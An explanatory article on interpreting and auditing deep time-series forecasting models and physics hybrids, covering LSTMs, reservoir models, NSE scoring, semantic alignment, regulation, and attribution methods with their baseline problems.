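# Interpreting and auditing deep time-series models and hybrids with built-in physics

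## Background: sequence networks, physical models and hybrids

A deep time-series model is a neural network that maps a sequence of past measurements to a forecast, a class or an estimate. Hydrologists use such networks to predict river flow from weather records, and others use them to predict blood glucose, indoor temperature and the weather. The older tool is the physical model, a set of equations relating named quantities such as stored water and outflow, with a few parameters fitted to data. Neural networks are often more accurate, but it is hard to explain their predictions or to know how they will behave in conditions outside their training data. Modellers therefore build hybrids, which combine a neural network with physical equations and usually train the two together, in the hope of keeping both the network's flexibility and the meaning of the physical quantities.

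### Forecasting from a sequence

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ, where each entry may hold several numbers, such as rainfall and temperature on the same day. A forecast is an estimate, based on the list so far, of a value not yet measured. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the task as estimating P(Y | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability distribution of an unknown Y given the record up to time t. Y can be the next stretch of the same series, a label or a single number. Many models return one best value of Y rather than a distribution. In much river-flow research, Y is the flow on day t and the inputs are the weather through that day, so predicting next week's flow also requires a weather forecast.

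### The LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the usual network in river-flow research. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997. It processes a series one step at a time and carries two vectors of numbers from each step to the next, the cell state c and the hidden state h. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) describes them as long-term and short-term memory. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, give the computation at step t as six equations:

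- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- cell input: gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
- cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here xₜ holds the day's inputs. Kratzert and colleagues used five daily weather variables and added 27 fixed attributes of each river basin, such as soil and vegetation indices. The matrices W and U and the vectors b are weights that training adjusts. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate is therefore a vector of fractions, one for each memory cell.

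The fifth equation updates the cell state, which serves as the network's memory. Suppose one cell has a value of 0.80, a forget gate of 0.95, an input gate of 0.5 and a cell input of 0.2. The cell keeps 95% of its old value and adds half of the cell input, which gives 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state in that position becomes 0.5 × tanh(0.86), or about 0.35. A final layer then converts the whole vector h into a flow.

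Training repeats this over years of records, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the forecast error. In earlier recurrent networks, the error signal that guides these adjustments tended to fade or explode over long sequences. The LSTM's additive memory largely avoids this problem, which matters for rivers because snow that falls in January may reach the gauge as meltwater in May. Kratzert and colleagues liken the memory cells to the state vector of a traditional dynamical model. Researchers also use "hidden state" more loosely for any internal vector that carries information about the past, including the LSTM's cell state.

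### Transformers and foundation models

A transformer takes in a whole window of past steps at once instead of keeping a running memory of this kind. As *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains, it computes a weight for each step from the match between two learned vectors, a "query" from the position that receives the information and a "key" from the step that supplies it. The weights are never negative and sum to one, and the network recomputes them for every new window. It then uses them to average a third set of learned vectors. January's snow can enter the May forecast directly, without passing through a hundred or more memory updates. However, this averaging ignores order, so designers have to supply each step's position separately, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length. Many designs shorten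 the sequence by grouping consecutive steps into patches.

Many time-series foundation models are large transformers, pretrained on many unrelated series and then applied to new ones with little or no further training. A forecast made with no further training is called "zero-shot". These models do well on general benchmarks. In a July 2026 snapshot of GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks, Chen and Wang report an error of 0.485 for the foundation model Chronos-2 and 0.816 for the best conventional model they list, on a scale where repeating the last season's values scores 1. River flow is a less natural fit, because it depends on rain and most of these models long used only the past of the target series. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), the newest ones also take in outside inputs and infer their effect without retraining. *Leveraging Exogenous Signals for Hydrology Time Series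 Forecasting* (2025) compared an LSTM trained on catchment data with zero-shot versions of two foundation models, Chronos and Sundial, and found the LSTM more accurate on 137 catchments. Only the LSTM had been trained for this task, and the Chronos version was older than Chronos-2, so the result is weak evidence about the newest models.

### One reservoir of water

The simplest physical model of a river basin treats it as a single store of water that rain fills and that drains into the river:

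dS/dt = P − ET − Q

Q = S/k

The first equation is conservation of mass, which means the change in storage equals inflow minus outflow. The second is the assumption that this kind of store drains in proportion to its contents. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses this linear reservoir and several related models as test cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Example |
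|---|---|---|---|
| S | water stored in the basin | mm | 100 |
| P | precipitation | mm per day | 5 |
| ET | evapotranspiration, the water lost to the air from soil and plants | mm per day | 2 |
| k | storage constant, which sets how slowly the basin drains | days | 20 |
| Q | outflow to the river | mm per day | 5 |

A millimetre is a depth of water over the whole basin, so 1 mm on one square kilometre is 1,000 cubic metres. If the store holds 100 mm and k = 20 days, the outflow is 100/20 = 5 mm per day. Over the day the store gains 5 mm of rain, loses 2 mm to the air and 5 mm to the river, and ends at 98 mm. The next day's outflow starts at 98/20 = 4.9 mm per day. Daily steps are an approximation. Solving the equation continuously, with Q falling slightly during the day, gives 98.05 mm for the end of the first day.

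A user can work out how this model will behave before running it. If rain and evapotranspiration stay at 5 and 2 mm per day, the store falls towards 60 mm, where the outflow of 3 mm per day equals rain minus evapotranspiration. With k = 40, the store would settle at 120 mm with the same outflow. So k affects the timing of the flow but not its long-run volume, and a hydrologist can check a fitted k of 20 days against how fast the river recedes in a dry spell. The models that hydrologists use in practice, such as HBV, connect several stores for snow, soil water and groundwater, but they apply the same water balance to each.

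The storage update has the same form as the LSTM's cell-state equation. With terms collected, the new storage is (1 − 1/k) × S + P − ET, or 0.95 × 100 + 3 = 98, where 0.95 corresponds to the forget gate and 3 to the addition. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues cite earlier work that established direct mappings between conceptual and data-driven models.

An LSTM cell has no unit or fixed meaning, so a value of 0.86 does not represent 0.86 mm of anything. Even its sign is arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of one cell and of the weights that write to it and read from it, the network makes identical forecasts, but a wetter basin now lowers the value it used to raise. The cell also does not obey a balance. Water that leaves the reservoir is subtracted from S, whereas the output gate copies part of the cell into h without changing the cell.

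### Structural and semantic opacity

People call a model a "black box" for two different reasons. Structural opacity means not knowing how the model computes its output. Semantic opacity means not being able to express that computation in quantities that experts in the field use. The distinction goes back to Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, which calls the first kind "access" opacity. De Felice and colleagues, writing about time series, also call it "structural". Facchini and Termine argue that each kind can occur without the other, and that both depend on who is asking and for what purpose.

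A small linear model can have semantic opacity without structural opacity. For example, it might compute two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each a fixed weighted sum of the last thirty days of sensor readings, with weights chosen by training. Each day z₁ then shrinks by 5% and z₂ halves, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the two. Anyone can follow every step and work out that about a fifth of z₁ will remain after thirty days. But if the weights match no quantity that an engineer recognises, nobody can say what z₁ represents. De Felice and colleagues make this point about linear systems of the form zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ and about Koopman models, which use a neural network to find a representation in which complicated dynamics become linear. The evolution of z is simple in Koopman models, but the network that produces z brings back some structural opacity.

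An LSTM with hundreds of interacting cells has both problems. Anyone can read its equations and weights, but no one can trace a forecast through them by hand. Facchini and Termine also observe that the values inside a deep network have only instrumental meaning, in that they are whatever values make the prediction error small. For a hydrologist, the one-reservoir model has neither problem. De Felice and colleagues want deep models to become more like it by having internal variables that correspond to experts' concepts, a requirement they call semantic alignment.

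### Letting a network set k

A hybrid model keeps physical equations and uses a network for part of the calculation. In the basic version, the reservoir model is unchanged and a network supplies k. Other designs use the network elsewhere, for instance to replace the rule Q = S/k.

In the hybrids that Álvarez Chaves and colleagues build, an LSTM processes the weather record and the basin's attributes and outputs a value for each physical parameter on each day. The physical model then runs as usual, but with new parameters at every step. The network's raw output lies between 0 and 1, and the modeller rescales it to a physically plausible range. If the permitted range for k is 10 to 60 days, an output of 0.2 means 20 days. Parameters that change from day to day are called dynamic. A network can also set k once for each basin, which makes it a static parameter.

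Nobody has measured k, so training has to infer it from the flow. Suppose the gauge recorded 6 mm on the day when the model gave 5. The derivative of Q = S/k with respect to k is −S/k², here −100/400 = −0.25, so each day taken off k adds about a quarter of a millimetre to the outflow. Training passes this slope back into the LSTM and adjusts its weights so that it gives a lower k in similar conditions. This works only if every physical equation has such a derivative, which is why these hybrids are called "differentiable models". The initial storage is also unknown, so Álvarez Chaves and colleagues run their hybrids over two years at a time and score only the second. By then, the starting value has almost no effect on a reservoir with k = 20.

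The water balance holds for any value of k the network produces. With k = 10 in place of 20, the outflow on the example day would be 10 mm and the new storage 93 mm, which still accounts for all the water. S is still a depth of water and k is still a number of days. But the equations do not guarantee that the learned k describes how the basin really drains.

### River basins and the accuracy score

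Much of the evidence on these models comes from the CAMELS datasets, each of which combines daily weather, measured river flow and basin attributes for many basins in one country. The US set covers 671 basins with relatively little human disturbance, and Kratzert and colleagues used a common subset of 531. The British set, CAMELS-GB, also covers 671 basins.

The usual score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Technical note*, write as:

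NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_sim − Q_obs)² / Σ(Q_obs − mean of Q_obs)²

Q_sim is the model's flow, Q_obs is the measured flow, and the sums run over all days. If the river carries 2, 4, 9 and 5 mm on four days and the model predicts 3, 4, 7 and 5, the squared errors add up to 5 and the squared departures from the measured mean add up to 26, so the NSE is 1 − 5/26, or 0.81. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than always predicting the mean flow scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The formula divides by each river's variability, so scores from wet and dry basins are on the same scale. Kratzert and colleagues trained their network on a version of the NSE so that large, wet basins would not dominate.

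The mean flow is a poor prediction in a strongly seasonal river, where even a rough calendar of high and low water is more accurate, so the same NSE can reflect more skill in one river than in another. Knoben and colleagues also show that a model can have a high NSE despite a large error in total volume. They added 0.7 mm a day to the measured flow of a basin with rare, violent floods. This nearly doubled the total volume of water (an excess of 97%), but the NSE was still 0.96. In a steady river, adding 0.45 mm a day, an excess of only 39%, lowered the NSE to −0.95. The results differ because the NSE measures squared errors relative to the variation in the river's flow.

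## What an audit of a forecasting model has to establish

A forecast with a high NSE can contain a large error in volume, but comparing total forecast and observed volumes will reveal it. Other faults do not show up in any score computed on ordinary test data, because those data usually come from the same places, instruments and practices as the training data. A shortcut that worked in training therefore also works in the test. Asking whether a model is "interpretable" does not help much either. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that the word has no all-purpose definition, because each field needs something different. Five narrower questions are more useful to an auditor.

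### Five questions for an auditor

The auditor should ask whether the model used the right evidence. Rudin recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their neural network for chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the images. The word describes the machine, not the lungs, but it can help to predict disease because hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. The test score stays high as long as hospitals keep using the machines this way. Better evidence than the score would be a prediction that stays the same when the word is removed and changes when the medical content changes. Attribution methods, which score each input's contribution to a prediction, can suggest which cues to test.

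A user who plans to act on a forecast also needs to know whether the model correctly predicts the effects of that action. People with diabetes often take insulin with meals, so glucose often rises after a dose. A model with poor information about meals could learn that insulin raises glucose. It would still forecast well for patients who kept to their habits, including those in the test data, but its forecast for a larger dose would be dangerously wrong. An auditor can check for this with an intervention test, which changes only the dose and compares the forecast's response with known physiology.

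An audit has to establish whether the model stays accurate outside its training range. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter, whose machine-learning model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Heavy smoke may have been rare in the training data, but Rudin notes that outsiders will never learn the cause. Such failures barely change average scores, since a model that fails on three days a year is still right on 99% of days. An auditor can withhold the most extreme years or sites from training and test on those. For conditions beyond any record, only general checks are available, such as whether a forecast flood contains more water than the rain and the basin's stores could supply.

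When a forecast is wrong, an audit has to find the cause. An accuracy score measures the size of the error but not its source, which in a snowmelt model could be a faulty gauge, a bad estimate of snow or a bad melting rule. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, and such mistakes have sometimes decided bail. Defendants cannot see the formula, so they cannot tell which entry mattered. Errors are easier to trace if the model has intermediate values that can be checked against measurements. For example, if the simulated snowpack matches a snow survey but the meltwater arrives two weeks early, the error probably comes from the melting rule.

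Finally, an audit has to establish whether a user can correct one part of the model and leave the rest alone. De Felice and colleagues give the example of a clinician who revises a patient's estimated state. All later estimates should then update without the clinician repeating the correction at every step. An auditor can test this by replacing an internal value with a measured one and checking whether later forecasts improve. An ordinary test score doesn't measure this, because nobody intervenes during the test.

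### Semantic alignment

De Felice and colleagues propose a formal condition under which users could trace and correct errors in this way. They define a concept as a random variable that has a meaning for the user, and a mechanism as a relation between concepts, written as a conditional distribution P(V_out | V_in). In their running example, an engineer monitors a machine's temperature to predict failure, and thinks in terms of overheating (the temperature is above a critical threshold), thermal stress (accumulated exposure to heat) and degradation (the wear that stress causes). Overheating is an "instantaneous" concept, a property of the machine up to now, while thermal stress is "dynamic" because the engineer also wants to forecast it.

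In their notation, the model turns the record x₀, …, xₜ into internal values Uₜ and then computes the next step's values Zₜ₊₁. The expert's own concepts are Cᵁ and Cᶻ. The model's variables are semantically aligned if, at every time t:

- for instantaneous concepts, P(Uₜ = Cᵁₜ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1
- for dynamic concepts, P(Zₜ₊₁ = Cᶻₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1

The internal value must equal the expert's quantity now and after the model moves it forward in time. The condition on dynamic concepts has no counterpart in models of single images. De Felice and colleagues warn that without it, alignment could decay exponentially. Suppose a model estimates today's thermal stress perfectly but wrongly loses 2% of it at each hourly step. After 50 hours, only 36% of the original stress remains in the model, although the variable is still labelled "thermal stress".

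Under their other definition, a mechanism is aligned if P(V_out | V_in) belongs to a set M of acceptable relations specified by the expert. The set can be as narrow as a known physical law or as broad as the requirement that more stress never means less wear. Both definitions matter because a model could compute stress and wear correctly but connect them through a dense network that nobody can follow.

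Exact equality is an ideal, so a real audit would need a tolerance. The definition also assumes that the record so far determines the concept's next value. Tomorrow's soil moisture depends on tomorrow's rain, so a river model could satisfy the condition only if its inputs included tomorrow's weather.

De Felice and colleagues sketch a model for the engineer as follows:

| Quantity | How the model obtains it |
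|---|---|
| Overheating now | Compares the current temperature with a threshold |
| Thermal stress now | Applies a neural network to the temperature record |
| Thermal stress at the next step | Applies a learned function g to the present stress |
| Degradation at the next step | Applies a learned function f to the present stress |
| Failure | Takes a weighted sum of overheating, next stress and next degradation |

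Training would penalise errors in the failure prediction, the present concepts and the concepts one step ahead. Without the penalty on future concepts, they generally drift, even when the model estimates the present ones accurately.

De Felice and colleagues suggest making g non-decreasing, because heat damage is irreversible. An auditor should check what that constraint rules out. A function that halves the stress at every step is non-decreasing, since a higher input still gives a higher output, yet it lets the damage reverse. To prevent this, g must never return less stress than it received. The sketch also gives g no information about future temperatures, so the engineer could not use it to predict what would happen if the machine ran cooler. A model with meaningful variables may therefore still be unable to predict the effect of an action.

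De Felice and colleagues answer four opposing views. One is that after-the-fact explanations are sufficient. They reply that users must still translate those explanations into their own concepts, which may not be possible. Another is that a model is interpretable if its dynamics are simple or follow physical equations. They accept this only where the inputs are already the concepts that experts reason with, which is more often true in hydrology, where those concepts include rainfall and snow, than in finance or physiology.

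Another objection is that forcing predictions through named concepts reduces accuracy. Proponents respond that concept-based models have matched black boxes on static tasks, and that designers can add "residual" paths to carry information that an incomplete set of concepts misses. But when a user corrects a concept, the correction does not change the information that bypasses it, and proponents acknowledge that controlling this leakage in time series is an open problem.

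The last objection is that labelling concepts at every time step is expensive. They suggest labelling only some steps, or using language models as annotators, and cite Steerling-8B, a concept-based language model that matched models trained on 2 to 16 times as much data. This is weak evidence for physical forecasting, because a language model can label a text's topic by reading it, while labels for thermal stress require measurements or a trusted formula.

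### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. She usually means models whose form is constrained so that people can follow them or so that they obey known structure, such as physical constraints. A hybrid with a built-in water balance could therefore count as interpretable, at least in part.

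Rudin's main complaint is that explanations, by which she means second models that imitate the black box, are unfaithful. If an explanation were always right, it could replace the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, users cannot tell which tenth of the explanations to distrust. It can also match the black box's outputs while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, an imitation of a river model could attribute to the calendar an effect that the model derives from temperature.

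Black boxes also make it hard to add outside knowledge. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A flood forecaster who learns that a dam will release water tonight has a similar problem if they cannot tell whether the forecast already includes the release.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. A machine-learned list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a weak comparison, however, because experts designed it by hand and it would be interpretable if its owner published it. In her more relevant work on electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while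 interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Finite data often allow many models whose accuracy falls within a chosen margin of the best, with different forms and different predictions. She calls the set of all such models the Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes some simple ones. She therefore proposes banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

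### Three objections

An interpretable model may still be less accurate. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, whereas a river-flow network has to construct something like snowpack or soil moisture from daily weather. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where networks also construct their own features. Her example from that field is an interpretable network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with learned prototypes, and it is about as accurate as the original black box. That result may not carry over to forecasting. The Rashomon argument makes an accurate interpretable model plausible, but developers still have to find it, and Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally hard and need expertise that many organisations lack.

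Thorough testing can support a decision to use a model for a narrow, well-sampled task, even if nobody fully understands how the model works, but it is much weaker where conditions change or users must intervene. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism they do not fully understand, because trials have shown what the drugs do. Similarly, intervention tests can show how a black box responds to a larger insulin dose even if nobody understands its hidden state. Even the "portable" case partly supports relying on tests, because Zech and colleagues found the fault in a black box. But testers can only check conditions they think of, and they have no measurements for a flood larger than any on record. Tests of the whole model also do little to help a user repair one part of it.

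Finally, physical models are also heavily tuned. Suppose gauges record 4 mm of rain a day when 5 mm actually falls. Calibration can hide the error by lowering evapotranspiration from 2 to 1 mm. That still leaves 3 mm a day before outflow, so the simulated river flow doesn't change. Hydrologists call it equifinality when many parameter sets fit the data about equally well. Rudin's Rashomon set is based on the same fact, which makes her hopeful because one of the many good models may be interpretable. But an interpretable model can also fit well and be wrong, so an auditor can't rely on fit alone. An auditor can, however, compare the physical model's 1 mm of evapotranspiration with a measurement, which is impossible for an LSTM cell state, whose value has no physical unit.

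### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. *Article 13* (European Commission text) requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the tested level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Only "where applicable" must they also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu text) requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

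The duty to disclose what could affect accuracy is directly relevant to whether a model will remain accurate outside its training range. However, Article 13 does not require internal variables to have a physical meaning, nor does it ban black-box models where interpretable alternatives exist.

As of December 2026, these duties do not apply. They were due to start in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include medical-device law. Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, although high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties were delayed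 partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside many products counts as high-risk. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A glucose forecast that controls an insulin pump would probably qualify, while a temperature forecast that only helps a building save energy probably would not.

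Guidance for US banks deals more directly with the evidence behind a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It divides validation into assessing the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. Where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, banks can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

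The guidance covers conventional neural networks but excludes generative and agentic AI. It is not enforceable, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. Its principles also apply to purchased models, so a bank should try to understand a model's design and development data even when the vendor withholds the code.

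## Explaining a forecast by scoring its inputs

Most methods for explaining time-series models are attribution methods, which give each input a score at each time step. A neural network that forecasts river flow from five weather variables over 365 days has 1,825 inputs, so each forecast comes with 1,825 scores, which software usually displays as a heat map. The map might link a flood forecast to last week's rain or to January's snow, and a hydrologist could judge whether that link is plausible. These methods don't change the model, so an auditor can apply them to one already in use.

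### Four ways to score an input

Suppose a model computes a storm's rainfall as f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is the duration in hours and x₂ is the intensity in millimetres per hour. A 2-hour storm at 3 mm per hour brings 6 mm.

The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. It is 3 for duration, because an extra hour adds 3 mm, and 2 for intensity. A gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. If the output rises with an input and then levels off, the gradient is close to zero on the level part, even though the input had a large effect.

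Occlusion replaces one input with a reference value, called a baseline, and records how much the output falls. With a baseline of zero, replacing either the duration or the intensity lowers the rainfall from 6 mm to 0. Each input therefore scores 6 mm, and the scores add up to 12 mm, twice the rainfall being explained.

Integrated gradients avoids this double counting. The calculation moves all inputs together along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. It averages each gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

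IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The line from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for duration equals the intensity, 3α, which averages 1.5, so duration scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for intensity equals the duration, 2α, which averages 1, so intensity scores 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, here 6 − 0, a property called completeness.

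Shapley values, which come from game theory, are also complete. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records each change in the output. It does this for every possible order and averages the results. If duration comes first, it adds nothing, because the intensity is still zero, and intensity then adds 6. In the reverse order, duration adds 6. Each input therefore scores 3. With 1,825 inputs, there are far too many orders to try, so the usual software, SHAP, approximates the average. Researchers have applied Shapley values to various networks, such as those that predict soil water and blood glucose.

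### The choice of baseline

The scores change if we compare the storm with a 1-hour drizzle at 1 mm per hour instead of with no rain. The line then passes through (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The gradient for duration averages 2 and duration changes by 1, so its score is 2. The gradient for intensity averages 1.5 and intensity changes by 2, so its score is 3.

| Method | Scores for duration and intensity, baseline (0, 0) | Scores for duration and intensity, baseline (1, 1) |
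|---|---|---|
| Gradient (uses no baseline) | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 and 6 | 3 and 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

Integrated gradients gives the two inputs equal scores under one baseline and gives intensity the higher score under the other. A baseline of (0, 2) would give duration a score of 5 and intensity a score of 1. All three results are valid, because each compares the storm with a different baseline.

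The same thing happens in real networks. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network to estimate the underlying global mean temperature from a map of one simulated year. For 2022 it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction with four baselines. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline.

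| Baseline | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Where the largest scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | A broad band from 55°S to 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | The northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
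| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

The zero baseline, a common default, would do little to explain why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. Its meaning also depends on the data, since zero is a freezing day in raw Celsius data and an average day in standardised data. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, add that an average state may never occur in reality.

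Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the data makes them more stable, as *FRInGe* (2026) explains, but the choice of which data to draw from can still matter. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) kept the model and the test series fixed and changed the sample of background data. The maps from KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, varied the most of the six methods compared.

### Why time series are a hard case

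Neighbouring values in a time series are often nearly equal. Suppose a lake was 10°C yesterday and is 10°C today. One model forecasts tomorrow's temperature as today's value, a second uses yesterday's value, and a third averages the two. All three forecast 10°C, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives today's and yesterday's values scores of 10 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 10 in the second, and 5 and 5 in the third.

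Each pair of scores correctly describes its model's formula. But if the lake always changes slowly, the formulas fit the data almost equally well, so two training runs could produce equally accurate networks with different maps. Neither map would show which day matters physically.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests a stricter version of this problem, in which two models always give the same output. In its artificial data, the later value x₂ is always a fixed multiple of the earlier one, x₂ = δx₁. The first model computes βx₂, and the second computes βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), where the added term is zero for every series that can occur. All eight attribution methods tested gave x₁ a non-zero score in the second model, but six of them gave it a score of zero in the first.

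The paper treats this as a failure. It argues that models that agree on all real data should get the same scores, and that an input should score zero if it adds nothing once the others are known. In this example, however, x₁ also determines x₂, so applying the second rule strictly would give both inputs zero and leave the forecast unexplained. The difference in scores can also be useful, because the models would give different forecasts if a faulty sensor broke the link between the two values, and an auditor may want to know that.

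Replacing values can also produce a series that would never occur. Masking a day's maximum temperature but not its minimum can leave a day whose maximum is below its minimum. The network never saw such a day in training, so its response may be a poor guide to how it handles real weather. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measured the statistical distance between altered and original series and found that it was larger with conventional masking than with the paper's own method. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline shrinks the whole series towards zero, and Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that the intermediate series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

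Some newer methods try to keep the altered series realistic. FIT and WinIT replace each removed value with a sample from a second model trained to generate likely values given the rest of the data. Dynamask uses a value from a blurred version of the series. The explanation depends partly on how good the replacement is.

### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, ran the first systematic comparison of these methods on time series with many variables. They built 70 synthetic datasets, most of them grids of 50 variables by 50 time steps. In each grid they marked certain cells by adding a constant for one class and subtracting it for the other, so they knew which cells carried information. They trained four kinds of network to tell the classes apart: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional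 network and a transformer. They applied ten attribution methods, with randomly shuffled scores as a control.

A network can classify correctly without using every informative cell. Ismail and colleagues therefore replaced the highest-scoring cells with new samples from the background process and measured how much accuracy fell. They also measured precision (the share of high-scoring cells that were informative) and recall (the share of informative cells that scored highly).

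The methods often found the right time steps but not the right variables within them. If one variable scored highly at some step, nearly all the others did too. In many cases the results were close to random, and masking the top-scoring cells had about the same effect as masking random ones for the LSTM. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. The attribution maps were much better when the data had only one variable, or when an image network processed the whole grid as a picture, so the problem seemed to come from mixing time and variables.

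Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, a two-step correction. It first masks a whole time step, recalculates the map and adds up the changes in all the scores. The sum is that step's relevance. For steps above a threshold, it then masks the variables one by one to get each one's relevance. A cell's final score is the product of the two relevances. If a step has a relevance of 4 and two variables have relevances of 3 and 0.5, their cells score 12 and 2 instead of both scoring high.

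The correction made the maps visibly sharper for most methods. In the convolutional network, it raised the gradient method's combined precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block sat in the middle of the grid, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the block moved between samples. A perfect score is 1, so the maps still contained many errors. The correction is also slow because the first stage alone requires 50 new maps for a series of 50 steps.

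Later work supported some of these findings and questioned others. *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) found that rescaling helped some methods and harmed others, and that no method clearly beat plain gradients and occlusion. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) placed the same data at different positions in a longer window of noise and compared the rankings of the scores. For integrated gradients on power-demand data, the rank correlation was 0.85 for an LSTM but only 0.03 for a transformer, though even consistent scores can be wrong.

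In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that a simple linear classifier that ignores the order of the time steps did particularly well on three datasets of the kind Ismail and colleagues had designed, and concluded that such data are unsuitable for time-series analysis. Ismail and colleagues' 2020 results therefore show that attribution can fail on an easy task, but they are weak evidence about networks that have to track snow or soil moisture over months.

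### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some methods, especially integrated gradients, do better in newer tests, but the ranking depends heavily on how researchers measure success. Many tests remove the highest-scoring points together and record the change in the prediction. Jang and colleagues show that this can hide important points. If one point raises a predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged.

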